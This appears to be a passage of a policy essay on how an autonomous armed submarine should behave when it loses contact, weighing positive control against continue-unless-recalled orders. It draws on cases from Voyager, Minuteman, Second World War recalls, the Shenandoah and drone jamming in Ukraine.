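Spacecraft engineers have used clocks of this kind for decades. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, explains that craft from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) typically carry a "command loss response", which starts when no command has arrived from Earth for a set time. Morgan's list of causes for lost contact includes broken parts and interference, which could also silence the submarine, as well as an antenna that points the wrong way and a mistaken command that switches off the craft's radio.

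The best-known case is Voyager 2, eight months into its flight to Jupiter. According to Morrison and Samz, in *Voyage to Jupiter*, NASA's account of the mission, the craft switched to its backup radio receiver if the main one had received no command for seven days. If the backup then heard nothing for 12 hours, the craft switched back. On 5 April 1978 it changed to the backup, and engineers found that they could not get through. A failed capacitor had left the backup unable to follow the changing frequency of signals from Earth. (NASA's *Voyager Telecommunication* dates the switch to 6 April.)

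Once the main receiver was on again, it accepted commands for about half an hour before its fuses blew and it failed permanently. Voyager 2 could now receive nothing, so engineers could not command it to switch to the other receiver. They had to wait another seven days for the same timer to run out. On 13 April the craft switched automatically, which gave them a 12-hour window. The tracking station near Madrid sent a command across 474 million kilometres, and almost an hour later the reply showed that Voyager had accepted it.

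A common explanation, that controllers forgot to send a routine command, is plausible, though neither NASA account includes it. The week of silence that tripped the timer probably began on Earth, because the main receiver still worked when the craft switched back to it. The controllers also had a distraction, since on 4 and 5 April they were putting Voyager 1's jammed camera platform through 88 test movements. NASA notes that a procedural error or a station fault on the ground can trip the timer, as can a broken receiver.

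The timer caused both the scare and the rescue. It probably responded to a lapse on the ground as if it were a fault on board. But after the main receiver died, only a rule that needed no message could have restored contact.

Around the end of 1995, the project lengthened the timer's limit from four weeks to six, according to *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, its plan for operating the craft for 30 more years. Any valid command resets the timer. As a precaution, controllers also send a weekly command solely to reset it, as Ludwig and Taylor (2002) describe in *Voyager Telecommunications*, so about six in a row must fail before the timer runs out.

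Getting a renewal signal through to Voyager 2 takes care because its damaged receiver accepts only a very narrow band of frequencies, which shifts as the craft warms or cools. Controllers therefore send seven copies at slightly different frequencies, five minutes apart. SpaceRef's *Voyager Mission Operations Status Report 3-9 Mar 2001* (2001) records that four of the seven arrived that week. Sending duplicates doesn't help, however, when a single fault blocks every copy. In January 2007, a ground transmitter failed and none of the seven copies went out, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Voyager Mission Operations Status Report Week Ending January 12, 2007* (2007).

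A correctly received command can also cause an outage. Universe Today reported that in 2023 a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. After that, every contact was likely to fail for the same reason. The craft had a stored instruction to realign itself on 15 October, several months later. JPL planned to try a command first and wait for October if that failed, according to *NASA's interstellar Voyager 2 probe suffers a communication breakdown*.

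Voyager is a precedent for the clock, but it responds to silence in the opposite way to positive control, by continuing its mission. When the timer runs out, the craft is programmed to treat the silence as a fault on board and try different combinations of its receiving hardware. If no command arrives after four rounds of this, it starts a stored "backup mission" that needs no further commands. The backup mission cancels some manoeuvres and switches off the camera platform, but the craft keeps measuring particles and magnetic fields and sending the data home until it stops working. Engineers loaded the first versions in 1978, after the receiver failure, so that Voyager 2 would still return some data from Jupiter and Saturn if it could no longer receive any commands.

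This is a sensible choice for a space probe. A stale order to measure magnetic fields does no harm, so the only error worth avoiding is a false abort. Other faults lead JPL craft to stop and wait. NASA's *Fault Protection* describes a "safing" response that ends the stored sequence of commands, turns off non-essential equipment and tries to keep the radio link open. But it adds that one-chance events, such as releasing a probe during a flyby, have to go ahead without interference from fault responses. On an armed craft, the one-chance event is the attack, and its designers would want lapsed authority to prevent it.

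### Renewal by habit

Voyager's weekly reset shows only that the radio link works. Nobody has to consider each week whether the mission should continue, because nobody wants Voyager to stop. A go signal to a weapon is supposed to show that someone has decided the mission should continue, but if a computer ashore sends it every day unless someone intervenes, it shows only that the computer is running.

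Automatic renewal in effect moves the default from the craft to the headquarters. The submarine is still under positive control, since it stops if the signals stop, but the headquarters keeps sending them unless somebody intervenes. If a strike kills the leaders but leaves the transmitter working, the signals continue and the patrol carries on under orders that no living person has reviewed.

An automatic go signal still has an advantage over continue-unless-recalled, because leaders who can reach the transmitter can end the patrol by switching it off, even if the submarine cannot receive messages. Automatic signals also go out on time when the responsible officer is asleep, ill or cut off, which avoids some false aborts.

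The alternative is to require a named person to review the mission before each renewal. The reviewer would check whether the threat still existed, whether the government had changed its instructions and what the craft had last reported. They would then sign the next go signal with a key that no automatic system held. Silence could again mean that someone had decided to let the authority lapse. If the leaders were dead, no signature would follow and the patrol would end.

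Human review adds another way for a renewal to fail. Suppose the reviewer signs on time on 98% of days and the link still works on 95%. If all the failures are independent, the chance of a successful renewal falls to about 93%, and the share of false aborts under the three-miss rule rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%. That increase seems small. The share would be much higher in a war that kept the only authorized reviewer away from the key for three days, so a navy would need deputies whose signatures the craft also recognizes.

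The more serious problem is that people form habits too. Reviewing 24 submarines daily means 720 signatures a month, nearly all of them approving what the last one approved. The reviewer will probably start signing without reading, which would make renewal automatic again even though a person signs each one.

Designers could reduce this problem by separating the decision from the daily signal. A named person might review each mission once a week and sign an authorization with a fixed end date. A computer would send daily go signals, each valid for three days but never beyond that date, and each carrying the person's signature for the craft to check. This would cut the 720 reviews a month to about 100. If the government changed its mind on a Wednesday, it could stop the daily signals and the authority would lapse by Saturday. If an attack destroyed the government but left the computer running,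 the submarine could keep patrolling until the signed date, at most a week later.

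## Missions that continue unless recalled

Even under a signed authorization with a fixed end date, the patrol stops within days if nobody is left to sign the next one. Under continue-unless-recalled, a missed contact doesn't change the mission. If the craft comes up at noon and receives no message, it goes back to watching the strait.

### The case for carrying on

Contact is least reliable in wartime, when the navy most needs the craft. Enemies bomb transmitters and jam frequencies, and headquarters staff have to move or take cover. Suppose a daily link works 95% of the time in peace but only half the time in war. The rule that ends a mission after three misses in a row would falsely abort about 0.3% of 30-day patrols in peace and about 91% in war, even if the misses were independent. A navy could therefore test positive control for years in peacetime, find it satisfactory, and then have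 most of its patrols abort falsely in the first month of fighting.

Submarines that go home when they lose contact with headquarters may also fail to deter an attack, because an enemy who expects them to do so has a reason to strike the headquarters first.

Nuclear planners face an extreme form of this problem. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that deterrence theory requires a country to be able to strike back however destructive the attack on it. On that reasoning, two retired US officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called in 2019 for an American "dead hand", a system that could retaliate without a working human command.

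Nuclear forces seem to have stopped short of that. Crews in charge of American Minuteman missiles must answer a prompt every six hours. If a crew does not answer within ten minutes, the equipment starts checking for a launch command from an airborne command post, but nothing fires without a valid order. Accounts of the Soviet system, Perimeter, conflict. A 1993 New York Times story said that, once officials had switched it on, it would act automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders broke. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book on the subject, later said that three duty officers in a bunker had to make the decision. If he is right, silence from the Kremlin passed the decision to those officers and did not itself trigger a launch.

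The Minuteman force became more dependent on messages over time. According to Blair (2015), a former launch officer, crews before 1977 could unlock their missiles without outside help because the code on the unlocking panel was eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. In reply, Blair cites the technical manuals and Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes removing the code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". After that, the code came with the launch order, so a crew that heard nothing could not fire. The command mainly wanted to save money on crews by letting one officer sleep on duty, so the change is weak evidence that anybody had weighed deterrence against safety. But it suggests that a nuclear force can depend on a go signal and still be expected to deter.

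The submarine's owners would find this harder to copy, because the missile fields have several control centres and an aircraft that can stand in for them, while a submarine in a distant strait may be out of reach of every sender. But an enemy may not know whether the submarine would stay or go home if it heard nothing. If the navy can keep that secret, a submarine that would go home might deter nearly as well as one that would stay.

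A third argument rests on military tradition. Before radio, an admiral who sent a frigate to the other side of the world had to trust its captain to carry out the purpose of the voyage. Modern armies do something similar with "mission orders", which tell a subordinate what to achieve and leave the method open. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) warns against detailed plans by citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where one set out in phases nearly led to disaster for the British.

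The tradition is good support for sending forces beyond contact, but much weaker support for letting a machine carry on regardless. A lieutenant told to hold a bridge until the army has retreated across it can judge when the last company is over and leave, but the submarine cannot make that kind of judgement.

### Putting the commander's intent in writing

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes filling part of this gap with an *advance control directive*, a document that governs an autonomous system for a specified period during which humans cannot reach it or intervene. Devitt's main concern is that someone should still answer for what a machine does when no human can follow events, either because they move too fast or because almost nothing happens for weeks. The directive is meant to tie the machine's acts to a named commander's earlier decision.

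The model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to speak for themselves. The decision takes effect some time after it is made and may result in a death. Devitt argues that such a decision can carry moral weight if the person made it freely, had the relevant facts and could understand them.

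In rough outline, a commander preparing an undersea patrol would sit down with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people who have run similar operations. They would rehearse the mission in a simulator that compresses the weeks of empty ocean and presents the important decisions at a speed the commander can follow. They would adjust what the craft may do in each situation and run the simulation again, and eventually the commander would sign the orders. Devitt expects these orders to be longer and more analytical than orders to people, with many more branches, because the craft cannot fill in what the commander left out.

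The paper lists nine things that a directive might contain:

1. a general description of the craft, including its range, sensors, communications and weaknesses
2. the conditions in which it can operate, such as terrain and weather
3. the types of mission that the directive authorizes, with their parameters
4. the legal obligations and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
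6. who is responsible for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed
7. safety procedures
8. what to do about a damaged craft
9. what the craft must record for a review afterwards

The list includes neither a recall procedure nor an expiry date, although Devitt's definition refers to a specified period. Devitt calls the contents indicative and leaves the details to each state, so a navy could add both under the mission parameters. Leaving them out would be a serious omission, because the directive would set out in great detail how the submarine should behave while out of contact, but not when its authority to do so ends.

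A directive would work much like a lease if it expired early, and would be the written form of continue-unless-recalled if it did not expire before the submarine returned. Because a directive can be written for either default, it does not settle which one a navy should choose.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Advance care directives have shown some use, for instance with dementia patients and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a large body of research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are deep enough to cover the situations that arise. Devitt answers that a machine is simpler than a dying patient, because designers can restrict it to a few functions and its goals will not change after the agreement is made.

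That answer is only partly convincing. Limiting the craft makes its own behaviour easier to predict, but whoever writes the directive must also anticipate the war, which is no simpler than an illness. With a care directive, there is also normally a relative or doctor at the bedside who can see that the patient's situation is not the one the directive was written for. Nobody aboard the submarine can do that, so its strict adherence to the plan is an advantage only while the plan remains right.

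Devitt's branches are also in some tension with the Goose Green example. If detailed plans fail because battle departs from them, a longer plan with more branches may fail for the same reason, though perhaps later. The branches could cover a broken sensor or a merchant ship in the line of fire, because the craft can detect those, but not a ceasefire unless some signal of it reached the craft.

The directive does better on its main subject, responsibility. Suppose the submarine sinks a ship on day 15, three days into a ceasefire. In Devitt's account, people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The commander could not have foreseen that a ceasefire would begin on day 12, but anyone who signs a 30-day attack order can foresee that the war might end before the order does. So a commander who signed without an end date, or without a way to recall the craft, would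 struggle to blame the machine. Devitt applies the same reasoning to inaction. If the commander sets a short silence limit and the enemy fleet gets through an unguarded strait, that outcome also results from a human choice.

### What a recall has to do

Continue-unless-recalled is only as good as its recall. For the submarine in the strait, a recall has six steps:

1. **Decision.** Someone with the authority to end the mission decides to end it.
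2. **Transmission.** The order passes from the government to the fleet headquarters and on to a working transmitter.
3. **Reception.** The submarine is listening at the right time, depth and frequency, and picks up the message.
4. **Authentication.** It checks that the message is genuine, current and meant for this mission.
5. **Compliance.** It stops attacking and switches to its fallback behaviour.
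6. **Acknowledgement.** It reports that it has stopped, and the report gets home.

The mission stops only if the first five steps all succeed. If steps 2 to 5 each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, a single recall attempt stops the craft about 81% of the time. Commanders can try again, but if they need to, something has usually gone wrong already. Under positive control, they can skip steps 2 to 4 by withholding the next go signal.

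This chain failed in several places on the morning of 13 August 1940, when the German air force was due to begin its main offensive against the Royal Air Force. The weather was bad, so Hermann Göring, the air force's commander, postponed the raids. His order failed at step 2 because it never reached the headquarters of Luftflotte 3, one of the air fleets involved. The fleet's commander, Hugo Sperrle, therefore sent his aircraft off as planned.

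In the neighbouring air fleet, the bomber wing KG 2 took off at 4:50 a.m. without hearing of the postponement, though its fighter escort did hear of it. Joachim Huth, who led part of the escort, could not reach the bombers by radio, so he flew in front of them and performed aerobatics. Johannes Fink, the bombers' commander, ignored him and flew on to the airfield at Eastchurch. Reception had failed at step 3, and Huth's aerobatics failed at step 4. Even if Fink guessed what they meant, they did not prove that anyone with authority had cancelled the raid.

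In the few hours that they followed the stale order, the bombers lost five aircraft, with 11 men killed and nine captured. At Eastchurch they killed 16 people and destroyed five British light bombers and a Spitfire, but the airfield was working again by 4 p.m. The crews wrongly reported ten Spitfires destroyed on the ground. German intelligence concluded that Eastchurch was a fighter station, and the Luftwaffe raided it seven more times over the following weeks, to no purpose.

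Fink should also have turned back without a recall, because Albert Kesselring, who commanded his air fleet, had told bombers to abandon a mission if their escort did not show up. The sight of the escort was in effect a go signal, and Fink had lost sight of his. He carried on because he did not want to be accused of disobeying orders, whereas a machine with the same rule would have turned back.

Later that morning, headquarters cancelled a bomber raid, but the 23 heavy fighters flying ahead of it did not get the message and went on alone to Portland. British fighters shot down between four and six of them, depending on the account. The air force finally gave the official go-ahead at 2 p.m.

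### What headquarters can know without an answer

Göring's staff could have avoided some of this if they had required every unit to confirm the postponement. But acknowledgements have limits too, which computer scientists illustrate with the *two generals problem*. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time for the attack but won't risk attacking until the second confirms it. The second confirms but won't risk attacking without knowing that the confirmation arrived, which requires another messenger, and so on.

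No number of messengers can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some fixed exchange of messages did, and take the shortest one that does. It would have to work even if the enemy captured the last messenger, so the generals could leave out that message. But then a shorter exchange would work, which is a contradiction.

Headquarters is in a better position than the generals in the two generals problem, because it doesn't need the submarine to know that its acknowledgement arrived. One genuine acknowledgement is enough to confirm the recall. If none arrives, headquarters can't tell whether the recall was lost and the submarine is still hunting, or the submarine has stopped and its reply was lost.

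Headquarters can learn little from that silence. If recalls and replies each get through 95% of the time, the recall fails in 5% of cases, and in another 4.75% it arrives but the reply fails. After one unanswered recall, the chance that the submarine is still on its mission is therefore about 51%. If headquarters tries on three separate days and hears nothing each time, the chance falls to about 13%, as long as the failures are independent. If a single outage is blocking everything, the second and third attempts add almost no information.

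A submarine may also have orders not to reply, so that it stays hidden. Headquarters can repeat the recall to make it more likely that the submarine has stopped, but it won't know for certain until the submarine comes home or attacks something. Without a lease that expires, a government negotiating a ceasefire could promise only that it had *sent* the order to stop.

### An objection that has to arrive in time

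The distances are much shorter in a Minuteman squadron, where buried cables join five launch control centres to 50 missiles. A recall there is one centre's objection to a launch ordered by another. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, a launch takes "votes" from two separate crews, so a rogue crew cannot fire alone. The base also explains that several centres acting together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. Without that override, a single rogue or mistaken crew could stop the squadron from launching.

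Minuteman also has a single-vote mode as a backup, presumably for a war in which only one centre survives. It is often said that a lone vote starts a timer, and that the missile launches when the timer runs out unless another centre has objected. That would be a form of continue-unless-recalled with a short wait, in which silence from the other centres counts as consent. The timer fits the mode's purpose, but it is less well established than the votes and the inhibit order, so it can support only weak conclusions.

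The inhibit order in Minuteman's original design had a documented defect. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), which reviewed Minuteman's safety the year before the first missiles were due to be ready, examined what happened if one centre ordered a launch and another inhibited it. The missiles stayed primed instead of returning to their normal state, and one more launch order from a different centre would fire them. Someone had to visit every silo to reset the system.

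The inhibit order thus stopped the launch but left the squadron less safe than before. The committee pointed out that crews would be in a real emergency by then, waiting for the go code and "quite trigger happy". An officer might act on any message that sounded urgent, and a single psychotic officer could now "act effectively". The committee wanted the inhibit order to reset the system automatically after a short delay, with logic to prevent any one officer from blocking a launch permanently.

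A submarine's designers could make the same mistake. If a recall merely pauses the attack and leaves the old authority in memory, a software restart or a stray message might revive it. After a valid recall, the craft should need a completely new authorization.

The committee also considered how to interrupt a "ripple", in which a squadron's missiles launch one after another. It saw little military use for this, but thought the ability worth having for safety, in case news arrived that the war plan was wrong or that the first missile or two had been launched by accident. Missiles already in the air could not be recalled. The submarine has a similar problem if it attacks a convoy. Its designers could have it check for messages between shots, although surfacing to listen during an attack might get it destroyed.

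### Orders that outlived the decision to stop

Commanders who cannot recall a weapon can sometimes destroy it. In March 2025, after President Putin had agreed to pause strikes on Ukraine's energy system, Russia's defence ministry said that seven of its attack drones were already in the air, heading for energy sites, and that Russian forces had shot them all down. Ukraine denied that the strikes had stopped, and the ministry had an interest in appearing to comply, so the story may not be true. If it is, either the drones could not receive a recall or nobody trusted one to work in time. Shooting them down replaced steps 3 to 6 of a recall, but Russia lost all seven drones. It could do this only because it knew where they were, and a navy often will not know where its submarine is.

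Outdated orders stay in effect longer at sea. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler, ordered all German U-boats to stop attacking, and most did. The next day, U-853 torpedoed the coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. American warships then sank the U-boat with its entire crew of 55, so nobody knows whether it had received the order. On the night of 7 May, more than three days after Dönitz sent the order, U-2336 sank two merchant ships off the east coast of Scotland, killing nine people. U-2336 returned home, and its captain said he had never received the order.

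His claim is plausible, because a submerged boat misses most radio traffic, but a captain who had ignored the order would have said the same thing. People on shore can't tell whether a boat missed an order or disobeyed it. An uncrewed submarine could log every message it received, which would settle the question if anyone recovered the craft.

In the American Civil War, the Confederate raider *Shenandoah* had orders to attack the Union's whaling fleet in the Pacific, far from any telegraph. She continued her mission for months after General Lee surrendered on 9 April 1865. Union troops captured the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, on 10 May. In one week in late June, the *Shenandoah* took more than 20 ships in and around the Bering Sea and burned most of them.

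Her captain, James Waddell, read in newspapers from a captured ship that Lee had surrendered, but also that Davis had proclaimed the war would go on. Waddell believed the proclamation. It had been true when Davis issued it, and Waddell had no way to learn that Davis was by now in prison. Even human judgement, which an uncrewed craft lacks, was not enough here, because old news can mislead a captain as badly as no news.

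Nobody with clear authority was left to recall Waddell. James Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent in Britain, wrote an order in June telling him to stop, and the British government agreed to forward it through its consuls, but it did not reach the ship in time. Waddell learned that the war was over on 2 August, from a British ship that had recently left San Francisco. He had his guns stowed below and sailed to Liverpool, where he surrendered to the Royal Navy in November. The Confederate government no longer existed, so Britain was held liable for having let the *Shenandoah* take on crew in Melbourne. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Shenandoah* and two other raiders.

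## What an adversary gains by blocking or forging signals

Göring's bombers and the *Shenandoah* missed their recalls by accident. An adversary can cause the same failures deliberately, by blocking genuine messages or forging false ones. Blocking covers anything that stops a message from arriving, such as jamming a frequency or bombing a transmitter. Forging covers both inventing a message and re-sending an old genuine one. The effect depends on what the craft does by default when it hears nothing.

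| | Positive control | Continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | No go signal arrives, so the mission ends: false abort | No recall arrives, so the mission goes on: stale order |
| Forging | A false go signal keeps the mission going: stale order | A false recall ends the mission: false abort |

Blocking signals makes a craft do whatever its designers chose as the default for silence, while forging them makes it do the opposite. Other combinations achieve less. Blocking a recall to a craft under positive control only delays the end of the mission until the silence limit runs out. A forged go signal affects a continue-unless-recalled craft only if its commanders have already recalled it.

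### Who wants which message to arrive

Suppose the submarine in the strait is waiting to attack a hostile fleet. If the submarine is under positive control, the fleet's admiral can prevent the attack by jamming the go signals until the three-day silence limit runs out. If it instead continues unless recalled, jamming gains him nothing while its owners still want the attack. If they change their minds, jamming could block their recall, and he could lose his ships.

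Other people may want the attack to go ahead. A third country might profit from a war between the other two, or a commander on the submarine's own side might want to wreck a ceasefire. Under positive control, they have to forge go signals once the government stops sending them, whereas under continue-unless-recalled they only have to block the recall. A rogue commander who holds the genuine keys can sign real go signals himself, which is easier than forging them. Checking the sender would not expose him, so a navy would need a second signature from someone outside his command.

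Blocking a signal usually takes less skill than forging one, because noise is enough to block it. GIS's *Eyewitness to war*, a report on Ukraine's small drones, describes Russian electronic warfare as far more effective at noise jamming than at systematic spoofing (deceiving a receiver with false signals). Signed orders should be even harder to fake than the steering commands sent to those drones.

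Blocking signals, the easier method, helps the target of the attack under positive control, because the mission never receives its go signal, but if the mission continues unless recalled, blocking the recall order helps whoever wants the attack to go ahead. Every armed submarine has an enemy who would like it gone. People who want to sabotage a ceasefire are probably rarer, but one who succeeds could restart a war.

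### The jammed recall in *Fail-Safe*

In Burdick and Wheeler's novel, the Soviet Union harms itself by jamming American communications. In 1967, an off-course airliner sets off an alert, and American bombers fly to their fail-safe points. Headquarters in Omaha identifies the airliner and recalls the bombers, but an electronic fault has sent the attack code to a group of six. Their leader, Colonel Grady, tries to check with Omaha, but Soviet jamming blocks him. He takes the jamming as further evidence of war and heads for Moscow.

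The plot combines two entries in the table. Up to the fail-safe point, the bombers are under positive control, and the fault acts as a forged go signal. Past that point they continue unless recalled, so the jamming keeps them on the mission. If the Soviet Union had also jammed the false attack code, the six bombers would have gone home.

Near Moscow the radio works again, and the president himself tells Grady that there is no war. Grady ignores this genuine recall because his training, meant to guard against forged ones, has taught him to treat such a late recall as a Soviet trick.

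Time called the novel a "complete reversal" of the real principle, under which bombers that heard nothing returned home. But Grady's crews were acting on what looked like a valid order, not on silence.

The magazine's better objection is that no single fault could have produced such an order. By its account, SAC had no machine like the one in the book, each pilot needed a spoken order to proceed, and the coded messages behind that order required authentication at several levels of command. These safeguards probably made a false go signal much less likely than the novel suggests, but they would not have helped a recall reach a crew that had already passed the fail-safe point.

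### Jammers who do not know what they are blocking

The admiral in the strait may not know the submarine's default. Without jamming, the submarine attacks if its commanders still want it to, while with complete jamming it attacks if its designers chose continue-unless-recalled. So, if he cares only about avoiding the attack, he should jam when he thinks the default is more likely to be positive control than the commanders are to call off the attack.

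Suppose an adversary sees a 60% chance that the mission needs a go signal to attack (positive control) and a 40% chance that it will attack unless recalled. In the middle of a war, he might see only a 5% chance that the commanders want to stop, so jamming would cut the risk of an attack from 95% to 40%. On the first day of a ceasefire, he might put that chance at 90%, so jamming would raise the risk from 10% to 40%. He should therefore switch off his jammers when the ceasefire begins, but he may not think to do so.

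The submarine's owners could try to influence the admiral's guess. A navy whose craft continue unless recalled has a reason to say so, since the enemy then has less to gain from jamming. But a navy that uses positive control could falsely claim the same thing, so the admiral has little reason to believe the claim.

An adversary may work out what a craft does by default when it hears nothing, even if the operator keeps it secret. A fixed default is very predictable once an enemy has seen a few craft lose contact. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation urging Congress to regulate autonomous weapons, quotes the analyst Paul Scharre's warning that adversaries can exploit any autonomous system whose behaviour they can predict.

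Often nobody calculates what blocking a particular signal would gain, because jammers block whatever is using the frequency. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes Ukrainian infantry who turned on portable jammers when they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. When Russian jammers were running, Russian drones in the area could not fly either. In 2023, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, similarly observed that Russian systems "tend not to try and deconflict their effects" (quoted in Unmanned Airspace, *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*).

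A fleet that jams all signals around it to fend off attack drones could unintentionally block a recall order to a submarine below.

### How the craft can tell that a message is genuine

Grady could at least hear and question the person speaking to him. An uncrewed submarine can only check the message itself, and it needs several checks because each catches a different kind of forgery.

A *sender's proof* is a code that only the authorized sender could have produced for that exact message. It exposes forged or altered messages. If the proof is a digital signature, the submarine carries only the means of checking it, so an enemy who captures the submarine cannot use what is on board to forge orders.

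A signature doesn't stop a *replay*, in which an adversary records a genuine message and sends it again. A go signal from day 9 is still validly signed on day 12, when a replay could wrongly renew the patrol's authority. The signed message therefore needs a date, which also exposes a genuine signal that the adversary delayed.

Even if messages are dated, an adversary can replay one while it is still current. Suppose a go signal arrives at noon on day 9, a recall follows at three o'clock, and someone replays the go signal at four. It is genuine and only four hours old, so it might restart the patrol. To prevent this, each message should work only once. Headquarters can number its messages, and the submarine can refuse any whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. Commanders can still send a recall many times, because the submarine acts on the first copy and ignores the rest.

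The message should also name the craft and the mission, or a recall meant for one submarine could stop another.

These checks make signals very hard to forge but do not help them get through. Even a navy that has solved forgery still has to decide what the mission should do when a signal is blocked.

### Which message needs the most protection

Under positive control, the go signal needs the strictest proof that it is genuine, because a false one could keep a weapon active after its government had decided to stop. Recalls can have looser checks, because an enemy who can jam the submarine for three days can already end its mission. A forged recall gains him little except speed. It stops the patrol at once, while jamming takes up to three days, and that may matter if his fleet is due tomorrow. The navy would still want some proof that a recall is genuine, but it could let more officers send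 a recall than a go signal.

Under the continue-unless-recalled rule, the submarine needs no go signal after it leaves port, so its designers can have it reject any it receives. The recall now needs protection against both forging and blocking. An enemy could remove the submarine from the strait with one forged recall, or block a real one so that the submarine keeps following an outdated order.

Those two needs seem to conflict, since a check strict enough to stop forgeries may also reject a genuine recall. A signature eases the conflict because it proves who wrote the message, however it arrives. Headquarters could send a signed recall by satellite, long-range radio and neutral ships. It could even give a copy to the hostile admiral, who would have good reason to pass it on but could not change it. Bulloch likewise relied on British consuls to carry his order when he tried to stop the *Shenandoah*.

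A new government that takes over after a strike on the capital might want to stop the war but lack the keys to sign a recall that the submarine would accept. Designers could give spare keys to several successors, but each spare would give an enemy another key to steal. Under positive control, the new government would only have to wait for the silence limit to run out.

### How often jamming breaks links in Ukraine

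Most of the recent numbers on jamming come from the war in Ukraine. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video into a target. By his count, Russian electronic warfare brought down 31% of the team's sorties. Unannounced jamming by his own side accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. Only 43% of sorties hit the intended target.

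His percentages are unusually specific, but they cover one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and he does not give the number of flights. His commanders sometimes insisted on flying where jamming was almost certain, which raised the losses. But the team refused some missions because of interference, and the 31% excludes those. Counting every mission the team refused, for any reason, lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%. The drones also used cheap, unencrypted analogue radios, so better equipment might have raised the success rate.

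Ukraine's jammers affect Russian drones too. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put the share of Russian long-range drones "lost" to Ukrainian electronic warfare at 45% over October and November 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. That figure covers many more flights than Jajcay's but is probably less exact, because it relies on wartime reports of drones that failed to reach their targets. It also includes decoys and may include drones that broke down. These drones mostly fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot, so jamming presumably disrupted their navigation rather than cutting them off from orders.

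RUSI's well-known 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month covers losses from all causes, so it is less useful here.

Both armies have responded by making their drones less dependent on the link. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that makers have added guidance that steers the drone without an operator in the last part of its flight. Other drones use a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. But a cable several kilometres long cannot reach a submarine on the far side of an ocean, so onboard autonomy is the more relevant response.

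That response seems to work. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS adds that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces may count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. Jajcay's team hit 43% of its targets without such guidance, so the gain may be smaller for good crews, or the two sources may be counting different things.

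Onboard guidance reduces false aborts by letting the weapon continue without its operator, but an operator who changes his mind may have no way to stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also warns that unintended attacks are most dangerous where nobody can recall the weapon. Being unable to recall a small drone matters little, because its operator has only seconds left to change his mind. If a navy used the same approach for a month-long patrol, it would be choosing to let the weapon continue unless recalled, through all the weeks in which a war could end.

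### Satellite outages that stopped whole fleets

A link can also fail everywhere at once with no enemy involved. On 24 July 2025, Starlink, the satellite network run by the American company SpaceX, went down around the world. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that it was down "across the entire front", and later that service had returned by about 1:05 a.m., according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*. A SpaceX vice president said the outage lasted nearly two and a half hours and blamed a failure of internal software, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025). Brovdi's and SpaceX's accounts agree closely, so these times are more reliable than the jamming figures.

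The effects on the fighting are less certain. Brovdi said his forces flew combat missions without video. Another drone commander, who asked not to be named, told reporters his unit had postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio. Neither said how many missions the outage had disrupted. During a later outage, Brovdi reported Starlink down along the whole front at 7:28 a.m. and gradually recovering at 8:02, according to UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation*.

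Ukraine's uncrewed boats are exposed to the same failures. In RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), the analyst Sidharth Kaushal explains that operators use Starlink antennas to guide sea drones and to view the video with which they classify targets. He describes what the boats depend on, however, and not a particular mission that an outage stopped. (SpaceX can also cut the link on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

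The clearest case at sea is a global Starlink outage in August 2025, which left two dozen US Navy uncrewed surface vessels adrift off California for almost an hour during a test. MarineLink (2026) carried the Reuters report, which drew on internal Navy documents and one unnamed person and described the incident as one of several such disruptions. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, also quotes a finding that Starlink showed "limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A link that works in a trial with one boat can therefore fail when the whole fleet uses it.

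Drifting for an hour did no reported harm off California. In a battle, boats that stop when their link fails would be easy targets.

### From flights of minutes to voyages of weeks

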